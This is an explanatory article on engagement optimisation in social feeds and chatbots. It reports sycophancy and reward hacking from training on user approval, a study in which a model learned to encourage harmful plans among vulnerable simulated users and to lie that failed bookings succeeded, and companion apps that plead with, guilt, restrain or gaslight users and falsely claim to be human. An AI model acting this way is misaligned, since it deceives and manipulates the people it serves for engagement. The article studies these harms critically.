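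The alternative rankers also reduced use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. If X's ranker had already been maximising time spent, reordering its choices to promote civil posts should have reduced that time. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

### Why the results differ

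The experiments may disagree partly because they differed in the size of effect they could detect. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of its measures. Stray and colleagues found a drop in polarisation less than a quarter of that size, which the Facebook experiment could easily have missed.

Facebook feeds also contained less politics. In 2020, political posts made up about 7% of what the typical American user saw. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, they made up 32%, partly because the researchers had screened out people whose feeds contained very little politics. A change to political posts therefore altered much more of what these participants saw.

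The experiments also differed in what they changed. Nyhan and colleagues demoted everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, and much of what replaced it came from sources with no strong leaning. A chronological feed brings less incivility but more untrustworthy content, which could move attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts that attack the other party, which may be why feelings towards that party changed in only a week.

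The effect a study finds also depends on the outcome it measures. Anger can rise and fade within an hour, while loyalty to a party often lasts for decades. Opinions about a new criminal investigation fall in between, so it isn't surprising that X's ranker changed them but not party loyalty.

A week of reranking on X had a detectable effect and three months on Facebook did not, so duration explains less than one might expect. But none of the experiments lasted for years, and each changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users. They therefore can't measure what happens when politicians and journalists learn which posts spread and write more like them. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* similarly warns that the 2020 results don't rule out that social media created polarisation in the past.

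None of these experiments tested feeds of AI-generated video, which could be ranked in the same way but would draw on a different supply of videos. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from a vast amount of content to a host who can bioengineer crisps to make guests eat more. But a ranker still has to choose from what people have posted, whereas a company that generates its own videos could make new ones to fit whatever scores well. Chatbot companies can already do something similar with every reply, by training the chatbot against a reward model, which predicts how well a response will score.

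## How chatbots learn to please users and keep them talking

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing. It can then continue a story or a forum argument, but it won't reliably answer a question, so companies train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good responses written by people or by other models. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, it has the model respond to many prompts, scores the responses and adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

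Part of the score usually comes from a reward model. To train one, a company can show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta does this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They use a standard formula, in which *a* and *b* are the scores of responses A and B:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

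If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score responses that nobody has rated.

People may prefer a response because it is right, sounds confident or takes their side, and the scores reflect all of these reasons. Rewarding approval can therefore produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to put agreeing with, flattering or validating the user ahead of accuracy or good advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge responses rather than improving the responses themselves.

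### Chai's pipeline

Chai, one of the apps that offer many characters, published an unusually complete account of how it tuned a chatbot for engagement, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The team started with GPT-J, a free language model that is tiny by today's standards, and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

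Paying people to compare replies is slow and expensive, so Chai took its labels from what users did. One label marked a reply as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of further messages (one, in the simplest version). Another marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. A third used star ratings, but 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%. The labels are crude, because a reply can be marked as a failure when the user stopped typing only because their bus had arrived. But Chai had 50 million partial conversations to learn from, enough for many such errors to average out.

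The reward model estimated the probability that a reply was engaging, given the reply and the conversation so far:

*R*(*r*) = *P*(engaging | *r*, context)

Chai did not use these scores to retrain the chatbot. It used a simpler method called best-of-*N*, in which the chatbot drafts *N* replies and the software sends the one with the highest score. Suppose a user writes that they have an early shift and should probably go to sleep. With *N* = 4, and a reward model trained on whether users continue, the invented scores might look like this:

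| Draft reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well." | 0.22 |
| "I'll be here when you get back." | 0.35 |
| "Good luck! What time do you start?" | 0.61 |
| "Wait, I never told you what I found in the attic." | 0.74 |

The chatbot sends the user the reply with the highest score, which is based on how often people wrote back after similar replies. The score does not account for whether those people needed sleep.

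Best-of-*N* can make a rare kind of reply common. If one draft in ten is a cliffhanger and cliffhangers always score highest, choosing the best of four drafts would raise the share of replies that are cliffhangers from 10% to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). With 16 drafts, the share would be 81%. Irvine and colleagues found that going from four drafts to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%. They stayed with four because extra drafts cost money and take time, and each second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

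### Thirty days on Chai

Irvine and colleagues also tested which behaviour to reward. For thirty days, separate groups of new users talked to either the plain chatbot or one of three versions whose reward models each predicted something different. The table compares each version with the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
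| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of the plain chatbot's users had still been active on day 30, the three versions would have kept 11.2%, 12.5% and 13.0%. The relative increases are accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the combined version clearly beat the one that rewarded only continuation, but its lead over the one that rewarded only replies users didn't regenerate may be due to chance.

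Rewarding replies that kept the user talking lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. This is likely because a cliffhanger, or a reply so confusing that the user has to correct it, can draw one more message without making the user want to return. Regenerating a reply is a more direct sign of dissatisfaction. The result loosely fits the warning by Kleinberg and colleagues that longer sessions can be worth less to users, although even the continuation version brought more people back than the plain chatbot did.

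Retention is also a proxy. The test recorded only whether people returned to a chatbot, and people return to chatbots they wish they could give up as well as to ones that help them.

### What companies have disclosed since

Chai kept judging its chatbots in much the same way. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used one of three small models, picked at random, to write each reply. The mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on retention and time spent, which the researchers treated as measures of quality. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told Latent Space, a technology podcast, that thirty-day tests were too slow and that the company had cut its feedback loop to about three hours. A three-hour test can't measure how many people still use the app a month later, so Chai must be relying on a quicker signal that it expects to predict retention.

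Character.AI has disclosed less. Its investor a16z, a venture capital firm, praised its model for holding people's attention and argued that the biggest winners would be companies "connecting user engagement back into their underlying model". a16z had a stake in promoting the company, and its comments show what investors hoped for rather than how Character.AI trained its models. Nie and colleagues call the methods behind both Character.AI and Replika opaque.

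Meta's own paper is the fullest recent account of how a company trains chatbots to be engaging. After launching its characters in July 2024, Meta released eight further versions of the underlying model and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day trial. Seven of them raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in the amount of use among those who used them. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies.

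Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet regular use did not change, and heavy use fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that scored well without engaging people, a failure known as reward hacking. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta's team then decided to treat it as a warning if the reward model scored a new version's replies higher more than 65% of the time.

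Nie and colleagues also explain why they did not use users' reactions directly as a reward. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a reward model trained on thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. Users also rarely reward a clarifying question, even if it leads to a better answer. Meta therefore used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples. The metrics it lists cover engagement, safety, style and how well the model sticks to its character, but not whether users were better off.

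### Manipulating a small minority

Company tests mostly report averages, which can hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), tested whether training a model on users' approval could cause such harm. The researchers had a small Meta model, which already had safety training, talk to other language models playing users. These simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

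In one setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, often about a temptation such as drugs or theft. In another, they asked it to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed without their being able to see it. At first, all the simulated users rewarded whatever pleased them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

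Most people seeking help would not reward bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2% in the therapy setting. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. Sensible advice for everyone would please 98% of users, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can please them all and score higher. The model identified the vulnerable users from their backgrounds, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the backgrounds did not say this outright. This meets the definition of manipulation given earlier, because training favoured the replies for their effect on people with a particular weakness.

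Neither of the two remedies the researchers tried fully worked. They first mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, but the model's scores on standard tests improved, so it looked safer than it was. They then had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the targeting of vulnerable users. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as before training.

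Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided which of them would reward bad advice, so we can't tell from the experiment how many real people would. They concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. A company would also normally combine approval with other rewards. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right.

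Later evidence from real users shows milder problems. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general-purpose assistant to earn the heart reactions that users give to about one message in a thousand. They compared three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. A small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised hearts by 28%, to about 1.28 per thousand messages, and lowered helpfulness by 16%.

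The assistant became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of messages from the original version and 2.8% of messages from the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A chatbot that learns to please people may therefore talk to them less, whereas Chai's continuation reward encouraged longer conversations. Han and colleagues broke their results down by topic but not by how vulnerable users were, so we still don't know whether the targeting seen in simulation happens in real products.

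### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that it was absurdly flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

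The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total.

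OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results comparing versions trained with and without the new reward. But the explanation is plausible, because Han and colleagues found that changing only the weight on approval shifted a model's tone.

The company's checks did not stop the release. In trials with a small share of users, people preferred the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt wrong and discussed its sycophancy, but the company gave more weight to the user data. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

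In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This can't be the whole answer if the flattering version also brought people back more often. A longer trial might have caught the problem if users had tired of the flattery, but some never did. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still choosing GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced its retirement, and some of them protested.

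Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, which included the March version that the company had just restored. GPT-5, released that August, validated users less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

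### What user feedback gets right

Companies still have good reason to study what users do. Meta found from real conversations that its characters were answering Hindi speakers in English. It collected examples of the failure and corrected a bias towards English in its reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. A team of English-speaking annotators could easily have missed the problem. Han and colleagues argue more broadly that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of the public.

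Users who approve of a chatbot's messages are also more likely to keep using it. Han and colleagues found that when the share of first-day messages to which a new user gave a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that person still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The odds were lower for users who gave more thumbs-down. The researchers controlled for first-day use, but cheerful people may both give more hearts and stay longer. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people coming back to ChatGPT shows that it is useful. That is probably true of most people who return, but it doesn't help identify those who return for other reasons.

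Feedback seems most trustworthy when users can judge the answer for themselves. Anyone can tell that a reply is in the wrong language, but the simulated travellers couldn't see that their booking had failed, and someone with a bad business plan may not find out for a year that the chatbot was wrong to praise it.

### Design, training and imitation

A chatbot may flatter users or beg them to stay without anyone at the company having intended it, but companies do sometimes make such choices deliberately. Meta let its characters send pictures without being asked, to make conversations more engaging. The version that introduced this raised regular use by 2.1%, though it included other improvements too. OpenAI's tone team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much such work raises engagement. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that,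 as of 2026, researchers don't know the main trade-offs of training a model to have a particular character.

Training also produces behaviour that no one planned. No one at Meta wanted an assistant that kept saying goodbye, and Williams and colleagues never told their model to lie about bookings. The evidence that the reward caused the goodbyes is fairly strong, because they became more frequent as Meta gave hearts more weight and changed nothing else in the training.

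Chatbots learn some of the ways they please users and keep them talking by imitation. Chai trained its chatbot on novels, which are full of people who sulk, plead and declare undying love. A chatbot trained this way might beg a user to stay before any reward model had scored a reply. Models also copy the style of the conversation they are in. Meta hid all emojis from its reward model so that the scores could not favour them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because earlier messages in the conversations contained them. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much comes from the text that models learn from.

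These causes work together. A Chai character may draft a plea because its training data contained many pleas. The reward model may then select that draft because users tend to reply to pleas and the company chose to reward replies. Imitation alone would not count as manipulation under the definition used here, but a plea that a reward model selects because it keeps people talking could. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after reward training, and companies rarely release both versions.

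## Messages that keep users from leaving

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app one more reply in which to change their minds. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how often companion apps use that reply to try to keep people from leaving, and whether it works.

The researchers first searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl". Users said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and on some apps more than half of the longest ones included one. None of the sets came from the big commercial companion apps, whose users may behave differently.

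### An audit of six apps

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish respond to a goodbye. An OpenAI model played the user, although the paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells". The model exchanged four pairs of messages with the app, and then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the 200 replies from each app and marked those they considered emotionally manipulative, and they nearly always agreed.

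The researchers found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five commercial apps. They found none from Flourish. An earlier version of the paper gave an average of 43%, probably because it left out Chai. The other four commercial apps average 43.4%.

The manipulative replies used six tactics:

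| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
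| Restraining the user | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic. If the commercial apps' users say goodbye about as often as people did in the three earlier datasets, between 4% and 9% of all conversations would end with one of these replies.

Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes public good as well as profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its record shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. But one app isn't enough to tell whether this was due to its purpose, its income or the instructions given to its model. Chai had published a method for rewarding replies that keep users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. It may have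 changed its methods since, or its reward may have favoured cliffhangers in mid-conversation over pleas at the end.

### Sixteen seconds or ninety-eight

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then had to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics. The researchers didn't test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

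On average, people who received the neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective tactic was a hook: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds, and all five were clearly more effective than the neutral farewell.

The paper describes this as a boost of up to 14 times, which is the increase in messages, 3.37, divided by the neutral group's 0.23. The ratio is so large because the neutral group sent only about one message for every four people. Jessie had wished them a calm and peaceful day, which doesn't need much of a reply. If a chattier farewell had drawn one message from each person, the 3.60 messages sent after the hook would have been an increase of only 2.6 times. The hook added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation,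 or about 9%. That is little time for one person, but an app that handled a million goodbyes a day would gain almost 23,000 hours.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry or guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then estimated how much of each tactic's effect on behaviour came from its effect on these feelings. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This pattern is consistent with people sending short, irritated replies.

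Guilt explained none of the effects, but that may only be because 15 minutes is too short a time to feel guilty about abandoning Jessie. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might respond differently. Enjoyment explained none of the effects either. In a later experiment, people expected to enjoy continuing the conversation about equally with and without the hook, at around 57 on a 100-point scale.

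The evidence for curiosity is also weaker than it first appears. In the analysis of that later experiment, curiosity accounted for only six or seven seconds of extra time. People may have misremembered how curious they were. They may also have replied simply because someone who says they have one more thing to say expects to be asked what it is.

Politeness also seems to have kept some people talking. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, 50 for each tactic. About 43% of these people answered politely and 15% objected. Three quarters repeated that they were leaving, so much of the extra engagement consisted of people saying goodbye again. One participant offered to talk later after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm: "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another told a pleading Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

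### Short conversations and annoyed customers

A third study, with 1,160 adults, compared the hook with a neutral farewell after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both, so it doesn't require much of a relationship. But we can't infer much from a difference of ten minutes about people who have used a companion for months. The study also didn't test pleas, which might work better on someone who is attached.

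In the last study, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app called Companiona and rated how they would react. The table shows their intention to quit the app alongside how long people stayed in the Jessie experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| "One more thing" hook | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 60 |
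| Leaving too soon | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt by the user leaving | 42 | 70 |

Unlike the hook, restraint and hurt also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think that the company deserved to be sued. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics, or perhaps to use only some of them. A company that used only some would presumably keep the hook, because it holds people longest and annoys them least.

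De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation (*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026). But the readers in the last study rated all five tactics, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the hook without minding it much, though it is probably easier to notice on a page than during a chat.

Noticing the manipulation may help somewhat. A newer summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), reports that people who perceived an intention to manipulate were less drawn in by curiosity. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people recognised a manipulative design and still said it influenced them. Both can be true, because someone who is no longer curious may still reply out of annoyance or politeness.

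The questions about legal risk are less informative because they measured what members of the public think, and participants rated the company's liability at 58 out of 100 even for the neutral goodbye. Their answers about whether they would quit are also only predictions about an app that doesn't exist.

The biggest weakness of the Jessie experiments is that nobody in them had decided to leave. The software told participants that their time was up and gave them a goodbye to send. A person who says goodnight because they have work in the morning has a stronger reason to go, and might ignore the hook or resent it more. The participants were also paid, so some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the job. Each took part in a single session, so the experiments can't show whether such messages lead to attachment or drive people away over time.

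### Notifications, levels and paywalls

Some apps also try to keep users who say they are unsubscribing. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, used Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as new users in November 2025, looking for dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. When they said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, the Nomi character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's character asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's character tried to make them feel a little guilty and then walked away. These were single replies, so they show what the apps can produce but not how often.

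Some apps contact people after they have left. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and researchers often couldn't tell whether a character or another human user had written them. Turning off the notifications involved at least four settings on two screens. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. One participant's Character.AI companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her human boyfriend, asking where she was and "why are you with a person and not me right now?"

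Several apps also tie closeness to continued use or payment. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Paradot and Replika give each relationship a level, which rises with certain kinds of use and unlocks features such as greater intimacy. Paradot told a new user that it was forming memories of them, then asked for payment when they tried to view those memories. One of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had an AI boyfriend who blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages for the day winning him back, then had to pay for more.

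### A catalogue of relationship tactics

Hiniker, Chen and colleagues call such tactics relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* draws its examples from the romance interviews, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and the researchers' own test conversations on Character.AI.

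| Pattern | Example | How it could earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting | Accusing the user of not really loving it | Arguments use up free messages |
| Isolating | Claiming that family or friends won't understand | Users pay to reach their main source of support |
| Manufacturing intimacy | Adding a note to an essay that thanks its human partner | Attached users subscribe |
| Endless coaxing | Telling a user with a curfew that a few more minutes won't hurt | Longer chats carry more advertisements |
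| Soliciting care | "Don't abandon me" | Users buy virtual gifts |
| Excessive validation | Telling someone that giving up easily is wise | Users come back for the praise |
| Gaslighting | Questioning whether a user needs their medication | Users pay for answers once they doubt their own judgement |

The tactic of soliciting care from users is older than chatbots. Karpas compares it to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults grew attached to Tamagotchis even though they knew the creatures weren't alive.

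The catalogue is useful as a list of things to look for, but it gives no figures for how often they occur, and much of the last column is conjecture. A user reported the paywalled arguments, but nobody has shown that a company profits from making people doubt themselves. Some of the labels are also applied too loosely. Gaslighting usually means making someone distrust their own memory or perception, and the medication example is closer to dangerous advice. Hiniker and colleagues also count it as coaxing when a general-purpose assistant offers more ways to cook potatoes, which the user may welcome.

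General-purpose assistants show some of these patterns in a more serious form. When one of the interviewees told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the question of whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. *AI Watchdog* reports that dark patterns appeared in roughly half of the test conversations in DarkBench, which covered 14 language models. DarkBench tests for several kinds of behaviour besides attempts to keep the user talking, so its figure isn't comparable with the 37.4% from the farewell audit.

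### Claiming to be human

In November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a law lecturer, asked chatbots on several apps whether they were human. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes a Nastia character that claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another on the same app said it was not quite human. A Nomi character said it was definitely human. Pi, a general chatbot with a friendly manner, said it was an AI. Some of the false answers came from characters playing a part, such as Oscar Wilde, and few people who ask an Oscar Wilde character whether it is human are really in doubt. The Nastia answer is harder to excuse because it directly answered someone who had asked to be told.

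Such claims may do more to deepen a bond than to fool anyone. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to software but respond socially anyway. Most American state bills on chatbots nevertheless focus on reminding users that they are talking to software. An autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that his companion had described growing up autistic in a family that disliked it for being autistic, a story that was false. He said that relating to each other helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

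### Whether anyone designed the pleas

Somebody at each company must have built the paywalls, relationship levels and notification settings. It is less clear why characters plead with users to stay, since instructions, reward training and imitation can all produce this behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues don't determine the cause, or whether designers know how often their characters plead. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that human-like cues may have become so normal that designers don't see an ethical problem.

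The user who created a character may also be responsible for these messages. The farewell audit randomly picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may cling because its creator wanted it to. The most disturbing reply Chen and Hiniker report came from a user-made Character.AI companion based on a mentally ill character in a book. It threatened to kill itself if the woman dating it left. She did leave, and said she was now scared to try another AI relationship.

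The audit counts replies that look manipulative, and some of them may be accidents or faithful role-play. But a company that didn't write a plea to stay could still be manipulating people if it noticed that the plea made visits longer and kept it for that reason.

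## Attachment and well-being over weeks of use

The farewell experiments were too short to study attachment. Over weeks, people may keep coming back for reasons other than enjoyment. Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking their phone throughout the day even as they enjoy it less. Emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs and feeling distressed when access ends, is more serious.

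### A month with a warm or a cool chatbot

The most detailed evidence on how these feelings develop comes from the trial Kirk and colleagues ran with the 2,028 British adults they had surveyed. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta language model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten completed the trial.

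The versions differed in how relationship-seeking they were, meaning how much they invited a personal bond by simulating emotion, talking about themselves and expressing investment in the user. Kirk and colleagues controlled this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the researchers add to the model's own partway through the processing:

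steered numbers = original numbers + *λ* × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other distant. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The multiplier *λ* (lambda) sets the strength, and the five versions, from warmest to coolest, used values of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.

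Steering a model is harder than writing it an instruction to be friendly, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of style mid-conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, steering also made the warmer versions more sycophantic, so participants may have responded partly to being agreed with.

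Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cool ones.

| Participants' ratings, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cool versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
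| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for advice or to discuss problems | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts with it | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

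The first row is an average over the month. In the first conversation, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from people finding the cool versions more engaging, and the rest from their finding the warm versions less engaging. A company that trains a chatbot on people's reactions to single conversations will therefore tend to overestimate how much they want warmth.

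Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, which looks more like sadness at an ending than a gradually building craving. People felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer versions.

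Attachment peaked when warmth was at half strength (0.5), and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 100 messages, and had another model score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama would with a multiplier of 0.28, which is closer to the multiplier where attachment peaked than to that of the warmest version. But the scores came from single replies, and a model that sounds warm in one reply may behave differently over a month.

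### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend line to each person's ratings to see whether wanting and liking the chatbot diverged within individuals. They measured liking by engagement and likeability, and wanting by separation distress. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency forming.

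This last pattern was more common with the warm versions, and the researchers express the difference as one more person for every 23. Suppose, for illustration, that 21% of people with a cool chatbot show the pattern, compared with 25.3% of those with a warm one. The difference is 4.3 percentage points, or about one person in 23. So if 23 people used a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, we would expect about six of them to show the pattern instead of about five. The figure does not mean that one user in 23 becomes addicted.

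Emotional conversations had the same effect as warmth, adding one person in 23 compared with policy conversations. Combining the two, as companion apps usually do, added one in 11 compared with a cool chatbot that discussed policy. All three comparisons were randomised.

The classification is rather loose because it uses only the direction of each trend, so it counts even someone whose liking fell and sadness rose only slightly. Being sad that something has ended is also not quite the same as wanting to go back to it. The researchers tested only whether warmth increased the pattern, not whether it might reduce it. A test for a change in either direction would have put the one-in-23 result for warmth right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the one-in-11 result would have passed easily.

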